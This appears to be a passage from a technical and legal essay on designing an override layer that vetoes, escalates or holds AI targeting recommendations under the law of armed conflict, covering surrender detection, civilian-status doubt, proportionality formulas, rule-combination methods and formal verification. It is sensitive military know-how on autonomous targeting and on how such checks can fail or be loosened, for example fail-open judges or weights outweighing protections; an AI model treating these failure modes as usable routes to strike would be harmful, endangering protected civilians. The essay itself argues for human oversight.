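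Errors in detecting surrender also cause problems that errors in identifying hospitals do not. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 soldiers in view are surrendering, and that a detector recognises 80 percent of surrenders but also raises an alarm for 10 percent of the other soldiers. It produces 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and misses 2 people. An officer who learns that more than nine in ten alarms are false may stop taking them seriously. The 2 misses matter legally as well as morally. Article 41 also protects people whom the attacker did not recognise as out of the fight but should have in the circumstances, so a poor detector does not excuse every miss.

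A workable rule here is partial. It lists visible signs, such as raised hands, a white cloth, a weapon on the ground or a person lying motionless, and sends the case to a human reviewer if any of them appears. Neither an alarm nor the absence of one establishes whether someone has surrendered.

Governments disagree about whether better technology could turn this into a full rule. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two views in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The first, which they trace to submissions by the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Australia among others, is that the limits are technical. A system may distinguish active combatants from those who are *hors de combat* without supervision if it can do so predictably in the expected conditions. The second, which they trace to Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement among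 others, is that the law requires people to make such judgements, and that reliable metrics for distinguishing fighters from people the law protects would be hard to find anyway. The partial rule is compatible with both views because a person decides the cases it flags.

### Doubt about civilian status

Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to consider that person a civilian. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy at West Point, says the drafters deliberately chose "considered" over "presumed". It argues that the rule is generally accepted as customary law, but that its precise scope is unclear and state practice is not entirely consistent.

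A programmer could easily encode this rule backwards. "Veto if the person is a civilian" sounds right, but it lets the strike proceed when nobody knows who the person is. The correct version requires positive evidence before the strike may continue:

Block if ¬EstablishedFighter ∧ ¬EstablishedParticipation

"EstablishedFighter" depends on the type of conflict. According to the ICRC's *Civilian person*, civilians in a war between states are people who neither belong to the armed forces nor take part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising against an invader. In a civil war, they are people who belong neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group. A legal officer therefore needs to record which kind of conflict the layer is operating in.

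"EstablishedParticipation" covers civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that they remain civilians but lose their protection for as long as they participate, so the predicate needs a short expiry. A farmer who fired a mortar in the morning and is eating dinner that evening has regained his protection, unless he has joined an armed group.

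For objects, Article 52 has a narrower presumption. It covers things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, and presumes that they are not contributing to military action if there is doubt:

Block if NormallyCivilian ∧ ¬EstablishedMilitaryUse

An army truck falls outside this presumption, but the classifier may fail to distinguish it from a grocer's truck. The cautious choice is then to treat the vehicle as normally civilian until someone establishes its type.

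Neither article sets a figure for how much evidence removes doubt, and Schmitt and Schauss's argument against a single certainty threshold applies here. The designer can list the evidence required instead of relying on one score. To use an invented example, "established" might require two independent sources, one of them an image less than ten minutes old, and no contrary evidence.

Sceptics in the SIPRI report object that the presumption demands contextual assessments that are hard to program in advance. They are right about the hardest cases. Software can detect a missing source, an old image or two conflicting reports, but it cannot detect that an analyst thinks the "rifle" is probably a shovel unless the analyst can record that doubt. A "doubt" button that any member of the targeting staff can press to block the case until someone resolves the concern would be a simple and valuable predicate.

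ROE can be more cautious than the treaty. In the checkpoint rules that Solanki and colleagues wrote, suspicion that noncombatants are present limits the system to observing and reporting, and ambiguous intent restricts it to defensive monitoring. Uncertainty triggers both rules, so neither requires proof that anyone is a civilian.

### Why proportionality needs a person

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, offer an unusually explicit attempt to encode proportionality. Their workshop paper takes the steps by which commanders choose targets and weapons, and attaches a legal test to each. It describes a hypothetical system and makes no claim that anyone could build every part. For a possible attack *D*, let IH(*D*) be the expected incidental harm to civilians and MA(*D*) the anticipated military advantage. The attack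 is legal under their proportionality test if

IH(*D*) / MA(*D*) ≤ *p*

where *p* is the highest acceptable ratio. A separate test for minimising harm selects the attack with the lowest ratio.

Both quantities must be expressed as numbers, although Kwik and colleagues accept that human commanders don't produce any. In their proposal, annotators rate how far each possible result of an attack serves a value such as military advantage or civilian life. A learned model then predicts ratings for new results, and the system averages these ratings, weighting each by how likely its result is. The legal tests are explicit formulas that people can inspect, though opaque models may supply the inputs.

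The formulas also have problems. With a fixed *p*, doubling the military advantage doubles the number of civilians the attacker may kill, and no level of harm is too high if the advantage is large enough. The ethical governor's table had the same defect at its top level of necessity. The minimisation test can also select the more harmful plan. Suppose plan A scores 100 for advantage and 10 for harm, and plan B scores 45 and 5. Plan A has the lower ratio of harm to advantage (0.10 against 0.11), so the test selects it, even if plan B would achieve everything the mission needs with half the harm.

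A third formula, for choosing between targets, shows how an "else" branch can go wrong. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The printed formula selects target *x* if the advantages are similar and *x* involves less harm, and otherwise selects target *y*. When the advantages are not similar, it selects *y* regardless of the harm, so the outcome depends on which target the programmer labelled *y*.

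A programmer could repair that formula, but choosing *p* is harder, and this difficulty is the basis of the objection that nobody can codify proportionality. Boulanin and colleagues describe critics who argue that military advantage has no hard metric because it depends on circumstances at the time of the attack. For these critics, deciding whether harm is "excessive" relative to that advantage is a value judgement that no algorithm can replace, so the person using the weapon must make the assessment beforehand. Those who see a technical problem reply that designers can program parameters and conditions for using force, and that the feasible limits will shift as technology improves.

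Each side is strongest on a different part of the test. How many people are likely to be in an apartment block at three in the morning is a factual question, and a good model may estimate it better than a tired officer. But more data would not reveal the correct value of *p*, because no treaty sets how many lives a truck is worth. One reason opaque models may supply these assessments, according to Kwik and colleagues, is that the assessments are qualitative and subjective. That premise supports the opposite conclusion, because if the law provides no outside standard, it matters a great deal who makes the judgement. Annotators who rated imaginary attacks months earlier are a poor substitute for a commander who must answer for the real one.

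An override layer can accept the objection and still do something useful, because it does not need to calculate proportionality. It only needs to notice when nobody has judged it:

Escalate if CiviliansAtRisk ∧ ¬CurrentAssessment

"CiviliansAtRisk" is true unless evidence shows that the strike would endanger no civilians or civilian objects. "CurrentAssessment" is true only if a named person with the necessary authority has recorded a judgement for this target, weapon and time. The rule does not test whether the judgement was sound, so it would accept twenty assessments that one officer signed in ten minutes.

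A numerical limit on expected civilian harm can provide a second way to refer strikes to a person. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models behave in simulated targeting, takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from a US military concept, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. ROE could use such a figure to send every strike above it to a higher headquarters. Treating strikes below the figure as proportionate would be dangerous, because a strike expected to kill four civilians to destroy one empty truck would fall within a limit of five and could still be plainly unlawful.

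### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* points out that they cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Kwik and colleagues translate this duty into repeated tests of every earlier assumption until the "execution moment", when someone takes an irreversible step.

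A layer that tests a recommendation once, before the officer sees it, does not implement this duty. It has to keep the case open after approval. When the officer approves the strike at time *t*₀, the system can store the facts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ behind the approval, along with a maximum age for each. At every later time *t*, it applies this rule:

Suspend if, for any *i*, *f*ᵢ(*t*) ≠ *f*ᵢ(*t*₀) or the latest observation of *f*ᵢ is too old

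In an invented case, an officer approves a strike on a parked truck at 14:00. The approval relies on two stored facts, that the road is empty within 200 metres and that the latest images are no more than five minutes old. At 14:06 a bus stops beside the truck. The first fact is now false, so the layer suspends the strike and shows the officer the reason. If the drone had left at 14:01 and nothing had replaced it, the layer would have suspended the strike at 14:06 anyway, because the last image would have been too old. The strike should not resume automatically when the bus leaves, because the officer judged the harm on the assumption that the road would stay empty, and that assumption has proved unreliable.

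Suspension fits a change that might reverse or a fact that someone can check again, while a newly visible medical emblem calls for a veto. In both cases the rule goes further than the treaty because it can respond to an old image, which does not make anything "apparent". It also falls short of the treaty because it checks only stored facts, so a child walking towards the truck from 300 metres away would not trigger it. Someone still has to watch the scene until the execution moment, which comes well after launch for a weapon that the crew can divert in flight.

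### Mission graphs, rule lists and fuzzy rules

Brutzman et al., Solanki et al. and Assadi et al. each store rules in a form other than a plain list of formulas. Each design handles one part of the problem well but not another.

Brutzman and colleagues represent a mission as a graph of goals, and the vehicle leaves each goal when it succeeds, fails beyond recovery or meets an ethical constraint. Constraints have their own exit because they usually call for a different response than failures do. A drone that has run low on fuel should go home, but one that has found a medical emblem on its target may need to stay and report it. A constraint can also require the vehicle to consult a commander before it uses lethal force. Software can then search the graph for any path that would violate a constraint.

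Such a proof covers only the graph. The model leaves out the conditions that indicate an imminent violation, which developers must describe elsewhere in text and diagrams. The proof can establish that the drone will break off after a "medical emblem" signal, but not that the presence of an emblem will trigger that signal.

The model's language, OWL, also assumes that any description of the world may be incomplete. Suppose a rule requires every strike to have an approving officer, and the record names none. OWL software infers that some unnamed officer exists instead of reporting an error. If another rule allows only one approving officer and the record names two, the software may conclude that both names belong to the same person. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge both features and are exploring SHACL, which developers use to check whether recorded data meet stated requirements. Such checks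 are more natural for a safety layer than inferring facts that would satisfy the rules.

Solanki and colleagues keep their rules in English. Their list has ten ROE, ten workflow rules and ten limits on what each machine may do, and every rule has an identifier and a priority from medium to critical. A lawyer can read the list without training, but a language model applies it, and the model receives only the three rules whose wording is most similar to the incoming command.

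That is a serious flaw in a restraint. The invented command "Destroy the truck at the west gate" shares no words with the critical rule against lethal force without confirmed hostile intent, but it does share words with a workflow rule about keeping an asset at each gate. The search also compares the texts more loosely, so the critical rule might still reach the model, but nothing guarantees it. A conventional program could test all thirty rules every time with very little computation.

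The tests by Solanki and colleagues are inconclusive. They gave four small language models ten commands each, none of which ordered a strike. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command in the policy-compliance category. A second component checked each plan, but it was the same language model with different instructions, so it may well have missed the same problems as the planner.

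Fuzzy rules handle vague words such as "near" by letting a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Assadi and Inverardi apply this to a care robot that must decide whether to open the curtains for someone who is undressed but distressed. The robot converts blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", and age into degrees of "young", "middle-aged" and "old". It then applies a set of if-then rules and averages the results, weighted by how well each rule fits. In their example, the distress score is 0.635, which is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

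The method still ends in a yes-or-no decision at a threshold that someone has to choose. It also requires many more judgements, because a designer must assign an outcome to every combination of inputs, and four inputs with three levels each give 81 combinations. Averaging would be especially risky in targeting because strong signs of hostility could outweigh a medical emblem, which a Boolean prohibition does not allow.

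Fuzzy degrees also differ from uncertainty. A hospital 300 metres away may be "near" to a degree of 0.6, and better cameras would not change that. A medical emblem is either on the roof or not, so a score of 0.6 means the detector is unsure. Fuzzy logic suits vague terms like "near", and might help a lawyer and an engineer agree on a distance. Once they have agreed, a Boolean rule such as "within 500 metres of a hospital" is easier to test and to explain afterwards than a fuzzy one.

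| Encoding | Form of a rule | Source of the facts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tests (Kwik and colleagues) | Formula comparing harm with advantage | Models trained on human ratings | Framework only |
| Mission graph (Brutzman and colleagues) | Constraint with its own exit from a goal | A vehicle that the model assumes can recognise violations | Logical checks of planned missions |
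| ROE list (Solanki and colleagues) | English sentence with a priority | Device data, which a language model interprets | Ten commands in simulation |
| Fuzzy rules (Assadi and Inverardi) | If-then rule over degrees | Sensor readings and the user's own scores | One worked example from care robotics |

### Rules that change by area and hour

Many ROE apply only in certain places or at certain times. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes a format for such rules in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, give each a risk classification and limit a drone's autonomy there for a set period. A drone with a high enough certified rating might attack a defined class of target by itself in an empty cell, while a cell containing a hospital would require a higher rating or direct human control. The crew would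 load the map before launch, so the limits would not depend on a radio link. When the set period ended, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode.

Carey wants these maps to replace human approval of each strike, which he considers unworkable under heavy jamming. A decision-support layer can use the same records and keep the officer. Each record would hold an area *A*, a start time *t*₁, an end time *t*₂ and the name of the person who issued it. For a target at position *x* and a strike at time *t*:

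Permitted = (*x* ∈ *A*) ∧ (*t*₁ ≤ *t* < *t*₂)

The layer blocks the strike if no current record permits it.

Temporary ROE are safer written as permissions that expire, on top of a standing ban. If a commander writes "strikes permitted in cell 14 from 02:00 to 05:00" and forgets about it, the cell closes at 05:00. If the commander instead writes "no strikes in cell 14 from 05:00 to 22:00", the cell opens at 22:00, whether or not anyone has checked it. A restriction such as the two-kilometre border rule should have no end time and remain until headquarters withdraws it. Legal prohibitions should have no time field.

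The designer also has to decide which position and time to test. Carey's maps use the drone's position, but a drone outside the hospital's cell can hit a target inside it, so a targeting layer should test the target and the area the weapon would affect. It should use the expected time of impact, since a strike recommended at 04:55 may land after the window closes. It also needs a margin for position errors. Carey would refuse to certify a system to operate autonomously in a cell if its navigation were too imprecise for that cell. By the same reasoning, a truck that appears to be 2.1 kilometres from the border, with a possible error of 200 metres, should count as inside the two-kilometre zone.

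A map can go out of date long before its time window ends. Carey concedes that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". A cell that was empty at dawn may contain a family by noon, and the name and timestamp on the record are more useful for a later investigation than for protecting that family. The classification is a reasonable basis for adding restrictions, but it should never be used to answer "no civilians at risk" in the proportionality rule, which needs a recent observation of the place itself.

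## Ordering the rules and combining them with the classifier

A single recommendation can trigger several rules at once. If a truck carries a medical emblem, is inside the border zone and appears only in a forty-minute-old image, the rules can trigger a veto, an escalation and a request for information. The layer needs a fixed way to reduce these results to one verdict.

### The order of the tests

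The algorithm fits in a few lines:

```
freeze the facts and their timestamps
evaluate every rule as TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN

if any veto rule is TRUE:
    verdict = VETO
else if any escalation rule is TRUE:
    verdict = ESCALATE
else if any information rule is TRUE, or any rule is UNKNOWN:
    verdict = SEEK INFORMATION
else:
    verdict = PASS

record the verdict, every TRUE rule and every UNKNOWN fact
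```

Vetoes come first because headquarters' approval of a strike near the border cannot make it lawful to strike an ambulance there. Sending headquarters the case would waste its time, and someone might later mistake its approval for permission to strike the ambulance. Pass comes last because it requires every rule to be FALSE.

No published targeting design appears to use this exact order. The closest match is *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents that act on someone's behalf, for example by booking travel. The method ranks outcomes as deny, escalate, hold and allow, where "hold" means waiting for a missing fact. The main difference is that the method escalates when something is unknown and only a person with authority can settle it, while the border rule escalates because of a fact the layer already has.

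The same work explains why the facts must be frozen during an evaluation. A rule may not fetch live data, and any new information has to enter the record before a new evaluation begins. Otherwise one rule could use data from before a bus arrived and the next rule data from after, and no investigator could reproduce the verdict.

The algorithm evaluates every rule even when the first one produces a veto. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI agents, does the same. When a prohibition and a human-review rule both apply, the prohibition decides the outcome, but the explanation still names the review queue. In targeting, a commander who lifts the veto on an ammunition truck because its red cross is fake needs to know that the truck is also inside the border zone.

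### The one-way property

No rule may turn a classifier's "not a target" into a recommendation. Let C(*x*) be true if the targeting system recommends striking object *x*, and let V(*x*) be the layer's verdict. Then

GoesForward(*x*) = C(*x*) ∧ (V(*x*) = PASS)

If C(*x*) is false, nothing goes forward, whatever the rules contain. The safest way to guarantee this is to give the layer only the recommendations as input and no output through which it could add a target. The guarantee then holds even if someone writes a later rule carelessly.

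Because the rule with the strictest result decides the verdict, adding a rule can never loosen it. Editing or deleting a rule can loosen it, so those changes need closer review than additions do. New facts can also loosen the verdict, as when a new image shows that a truck has no emblem.

A loosely worded specification can lose the property. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a component that returns allow, block or needs-approval. A signal from the AI agent can raise "allow" to "needs approval" but can never weaken a block. An earlier version of the specification was vague enough to let the signal weaken a block. A targeting rule such as "if the classifier is unsure, send the case to an officer" has the same flaw if it replaces a veto with an escalation.

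Musandu's key safety switch lacks the property because some of its rules start attacks. The "by-pass" rule, also in *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), lets the weapon note a new set of observations without overriding the set it is already acting on, so new evidence might not restrict an attack in progress.

The property also means that if the classifier misses a rocket launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops, no rule can add it to the list, and a person has to raise it some other way. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, recommend one-way combinations only where a wrongly strict outcome is much less harmful than a wrongly loose one, and they warn against them where strictness itself does harm, as with a withheld emergency call. Deliberate strikes on trucks usually meet that condition, but a ship's defence against an incoming missile may not, since a few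 seconds' delay could kill the crew.

### First match and "deny overrides"

Many network firewalls read a list of rules from the top and stop at the first one that applies. This first-match method is quick and gives one clear reason for each result, but the result depends on the order of the rules. Suppose rule 4 passes strikes in cell 14 between 02:00 and 05:00, and rule 9 vetoes strikes on anything with a medical emblem. For a strike in cell 14 at 03:00, the engine stops at rule 4 and never checks for the emblem. Listing all the vetoes first would fix this, but the problem would return if someone later inserted a pass rule above a veto.

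Access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may open or change what, offers a sturdier method called "deny overrides", in which the order of the rules makes no difference. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it formally. If any rule denies an action, the system blocks it. If at least one rule permits the action and none denies it, the system allows it. If no rule does either, a default applies.

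The override layer extends this method from two outcomes to four. It passes a recommendation when no rule applies, whereas *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), another design for companies' AI systems, denies any request that no rule covers. Passing by default is tolerable because a passed recommendation only goes to an officer, who makes the decision, and because some of the rules, such as the one on doubtful civilian status, require positive evidence. Without such rules, the layer would pass recommendations in every situation its designers had not foreseen.

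*A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter. Its experiment tested 184 generated data requests against two policies, the caller's and the dataset's. Both policies permitted 12 requests, both refused 137, and they disagreed about the other 35. The deny-overrides method admitted only the 12 that both permitted. Letting the dataset's policy decide alone admitted 24, including 12 that the caller's policy refused. Two allies with different rules of engagement would face the same choice of method. The design also records what each of five methods would have decided, so an investigator can see whether the outcome depended on the method.

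Some evidence suggests that combining sources this way prevents errors. Handschuh and colleagues report the results of a hackathon team whose software paid invoices, though they did not rerun the tests. Of 300 synthetic invoices that should not have been paid, the software paid 178 when it used a language model alone, 89 when it used ordinary code checks alone, and none when either could stop a payment. On a blind set of 600, before the team added further checks, the combination still let 29 through.

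False alarms also accumulate. In the first test, the combination held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. If ten independent rules each wrongly stopped 2 percent of lawful strikes, together they would stop 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Officers who see that many mistaken stops may press for weaker rules, so a designer should measure how many stops each rule adds.

### Exception clauses and ranked principles

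SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) handle conflicts by writing exceptions into each rule. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, apply them to a robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a training programme. One rule reads roughly as follows:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
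- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask for the patient's input on a screen,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The robot's software reads the clauses from top to bottom, and the last true clause determines the action. Enforcing the rules added negligible running time in tests, both in simulation and on a real robot.

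This form suits the law because legal protections have exceptions of their own. A lawyer can see the medical rule, the loss of protection and the required warning in one place. But the form also lets a later clause undo an earlier protection. If someone appended "unless the target is of high value, in which case pass" to the medical rule, that clause would override the others for any high-value target.

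Rule order can also keep a protective check from running. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. A surrender check placed late in a similar chain might never run. Exception clauses are therefore safest inside a single rule, where an exception can remove only that rule's objection. The deny-overrides method can then settle conflicts between rules.

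*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) ranks principles by priority instead of writing exceptions to them. Its program compares actions by their number of violations at the highest priority level, and moves down a level only if they tie. The action with fewer violations ranks higher. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so the program ranks lying to an attacker about someone's location above revealing it. No rule has to mention lying to attackers, and the output still records the lie as a violation. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its principles do not rank either one higher. In a targeting case, such a tie would be a good reason to escalate.

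When principles are ranked, any of them can be overridden unless the designer marks it as a hard constraint. Even then, Drechsler and Plump's rule for hard constraints rejects a violating action only if some alternative has no such violation. If a targeting system compared only strikes and all of them were unlawful, it could select the least bad one, so "do not strike" must always be among the options.

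### Weighted scoring

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argues for using weights in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas and adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026. He says officers already trade military effect against civilian harm, and confidence against time pressure, and that a machine could make the same trade-offs using weights that commanders assign in advance. The weights would be explicit, logged and open to challenge, and the commander who set them would answer for the result. Omand chaired a commission in 2014 that concluded nobody could program lethal autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations, but advances in AI have since changed his mind.

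Omand's best point is that some questions are matters of degree. A list of vetoes cannot express that six expected civilian deaths are worse than two, or that one of two lawful strikes is better than the other. His argument from transparency is weaker, because a Boolean rule is just as easy to log. A recorded weight of 0.3 on civilian harm also shows what the commander chose, but not whether the choice was lawful. Omand does not say whether any prohibition would be exempt from the weighing. If none were, a high enough military value could outweigh the presence of a medical emblem.

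Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to derive the weights automatically for simulations with too many cases for a person to judge. In their synthetic example, an autonomous weapon faces two scenarios. Scenario 1 scores 15 for force protection, a stand-in for military advantage, and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 scores 8 and 10 respectively. They use the weighted totals to determine in which scenario using the weapon is more favourable, and calculate the weights in three ways.

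| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the simulated variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Entropy compared with the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The second method reverses the ranking. With a weight *w* on force protection, the totals are 4 + 11*w* and 10 − 2*w*, which are equal at *w* = 6/13, or about 0.46. Near that value, a small change in the weight can change which scenario ranks higher.

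The first method's formula also works against its aim. Akay and colleagues want to give less weight to an attribute whose variance is similar across the options, but entropy is highest when the variance is evenly spread, so the formula gives such an attribute more weight. The variance of force protection splits 74 to 26 between the scenarios, more evenly than the 20 to 80 split for proportionality, so force protection gets the larger weight. Using one minus the entropy, measured in bits, would better match the stated aim. It would give force protection a weight of about 0.38 and put Scenario 2 first.

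They designed the method for testing, with people choosing the measures beforehand and the course of action afterwards, but they add that an autonomous system could also use it to decide whether to fire, with or without a human's prior judgement. Variation in a simulation would then determine how much proportionality counts.

Weights would be safer to use after the override layer, to rank the recommendations that have passed it. A poor weight might then place a strike too high on the officer's list, but it could not restore a strike that a rule had stopped.

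### A truck in smoke

In a hypothetical case, the classifier labels a vehicle "military cargo truck" with a score of 0.97. Smoke covers the vehicle's roof and sides, and the emblem detector finds no emblem. The vehicle is not on the medical list, and nobody has reported it as an ambulance.

If smoke hides the emblem, code with only two truth values still has to store the detector's result as true or false. Many programs would store "false", so the veto rule would not apply and the recommendation would pass. The classifier's high score doesn't rule out an ambulance, because an army can build one on the same chassis as a cargo truck, and the classifier may be right only about the chassis.

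Three-valued logic adds "unknown". A convenient way to calculate with it is to write false as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The ½ only marks a missing answer and is not a probability. Applied to the rule for medical units, this gives:

Medical = max(½, 0, 0) = ½

ProtectionLost = 0

Veto = min(½, 1 − 0) = ½

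The veto rule evaluates to UNKNOWN, so the layer requests more information. A second image, taken after the smoke clears, shows a red cross on the roof. "EmblemVisible" becomes 1, the rule becomes TRUE, and the layer vetoes the strike.

Unknown facts don't always cause delay. If the vehicle had been on the medical list, the calculation would have been max(½, 1, 0) = 1, and the layer would have vetoed the strike without requesting another image, despite the smoke. But the logic is sometimes overcautious. "A or not A" is always true in ordinary logic, but here it is unknown when A is unknown, so a badly written rule could request an image that would make no difference to the result.

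The emblem detector must have an output for cases where the vehicle was not clearly visible, and a designer has to decide which other missing facts count as unknown. The rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use treats a missing fact as unknown unless the programmer has declared the relevant data complete. If the medical list has no entry for a vehicle, the rules can safely treat "the vehicle is on the medical list" as false, but not "the vehicle is medical", because no list contains every ambulance.

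Checks that reach no verdict need the same care. In *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), which concerns software that decides whether records refer to the same entity, an indeterminate check counts as unknown evidence and blocks a pass. Handschuh and colleagues found two systems at their hackathon that did the opposite. One recorded an unreachable judge as "yes", and the other recorded an unreadable reply as "clean". *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) recommends a separate "unevaluated" state for such checks, because counting them as compliant would inflate every estimate of reliability. If the override layer crashes, it should block the recommendation and record a technical fault, so that nobody later mistakes the block for a finding that the target was protected.

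### Civilians nearby, and whether to ask first

Now suppose three civilians are standing near the truck, the smoke still covers it, and nobody has recorded a proportionality assessment. The escalation rule is TRUE and the medical rule is still UNKNOWN, so the algorithm returns "escalate" and attaches the open question of whether the truck carries a medical emblem.

| Situation | If unknown counts as false | Three-valued logic |
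|---|---|---|
| Smoke, no civilians nearby | Pass | Seek information |
| Smoke, civilians nearby | Escalate, with no mention of the emblem | Escalate, with the question attached |
| Second image shows the emblem | Veto | Veto |

There is a good case for requesting more information before escalating to the commander. If the next image shows a red cross, the veto blocks the strike and the commander never has to review it. Until the image arrives, the commander can't properly judge proportionality, because striking the truck may offer no military advantage that could lawfully count. A busy commander might also guess what the image will show, and the guess could then look like an authorised decision.

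On the other hand, a commander must assess the civilians' presence unless the image produces a veto, and waiting for the image delays that assessment. Suppose an image takes two minutes, an assessment takes ten, and 5 of 100 such trucks carry an emblem. Requesting the image first saves 50 minutes of commanders' time but delays the other 95 assessments by a total of 190 minutes. Unlike the layer, the commander may also have the authority to send a second drone.

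It is better to do both at once. The layer can request the image as soon as it escalates, and withdraw the case from the commander if the image leads to a veto. Most importantly, the commander's approval must not settle the question the image is meant to answer. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, approval by a person with authority never changes the earlier verdict. It updates the record and triggers a fresh evaluation of every rule. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* likewise requires a new authorisation after a human decision. In the truck example, a recorded proportionality assessment would make the escalation rule FALSE, but the medical rule would remain UNKNOWN, so the layer would still seek information. Without this safeguard, ranking escalation above a request for information would make the layer less strict, since an approval could let a strike proceed despite a possible veto.

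### Checking every combination

The logic of a small layer can be tested completely. Suppose a hypothetical layer has three veto rules, three escalation rules and two information rules, each based on its own predicate. If each of the eight predicates has three possible values, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations, and an ordinary computer can run them all in less than a second.

| Verdict | Combinations |
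|---|---|
| Veto | 4,617 |
| Escalate | 1,368 |
| Seek information | 575 |
| Pass | 1 |

A combination passes only if all eight predicates are false. If a programmer treats unknown as false, 256 combinations pass, and 255 of them contain at least one unanswered question. A test with only true and false inputs would never reveal this error. In the table, at least one possible veto is unresolved in 1,197 of the 1,368 escalations, so the treatment of open questions matters there too. These figures count combinations, and some will be far more common in the field than others.

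For each combination, the test program can check that the layer returns exactly one verdict, and that it returns a pass only if every rule is FALSE. It can also replace the unknowns with every mix of true and false and check that no veto or pass changes. With eight predicates, this means comparing 4⁸, or 65,536, pairs of original and filled-in combinations.

At a million combinations a second, testing every combination of predicate values takes about an hour for twenty predicates and more than six years for thirty. But the final verdict depends only on the value of each rule, so a tester can check the rules one at a time and then check the code that combines them. The medical rule, for example, has six predicates and needs only 729 combinations.

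*Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists five properties for a system that authorises an AI agent's actions. Enumeration can test only some of them, including whether the same inputs always produce the same verdict and whether every valid input produces one. It can't show that nothing bypasses the check, so an engineer has to trace every route by which a recommendation could reach the officer's screen. For example, if the screen shows a strike two seconds before the veto, the officer has already seen the proposal.

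### What formal verification has proved about governors

Model checking covers more than a table of inputs because it explores every possible sequence of events in a program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies it to a governor for a small robot. The paper's "consequence engine" simulates each action available to the robot, predicts the effects on the robot and people nearby, and keeps the actions with the least bad outcomes.

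One set of proofs covered the engine alone, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human falls into a hole, the robot falls into it, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in one. That makes 2¹⁶ (65,536) situations. The model checker proved that whenever the engine selected an action that it predicted would let a human fall, it had predicted the same outcome for every other action. Similar proofs for the other outcomes confirmed that the engine followed its intended priorities.

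Before that, they had put the engine in a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid, with two humans who might walk towards a hole in the middle. They could not prove that the humans would stay safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They could prove only that a human did not fall if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. One human never fell, but the other fell with a probability of about 72 percent. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, close to its goal, before it could detect that anyone was in danger. The engine considered only one action at a time, so it could not account for how the move would leave the robot badly placed for a rescue.

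The engine's priorities were correct throughout, but a person still usually fell. A targeting layer with sound logic can fail in the same way if it receives a case too late or with the wrong facts. Dennis and colleagues note that the engine depends on the quality of its simulator and that someone else must choose the priorities. In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, two of them helped prove that an agent would never carry out a plan it knew to be unethical if an ethical one was available. Such a proof holds only if the agent's information is right, and Drechsler and Plump accept the same limit for their own program.

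For an override layer, model checking is most useful for events that overlap in time. A designer might want to prove that no strike passes after a veto until a named person has cleared it. Suppose a commander approves the truck strike just as the image with the red cross arrives. The software might process either one first, and a model checker would try both orders because a bug might appear in only one of them.

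## Deciding when to seek more information

An override layer with three-valued logic requests information whenever one of its rules evaluates to UNKNOWN. The designer must decide how weak a detector's output must be to count as unknown, and how long the layer should keep requesting information. The law of armed conflict partly settles both questions, and decision theory provides some useful calculations.

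### The duty to verify

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is neither civilian nor specially protected, and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking it.

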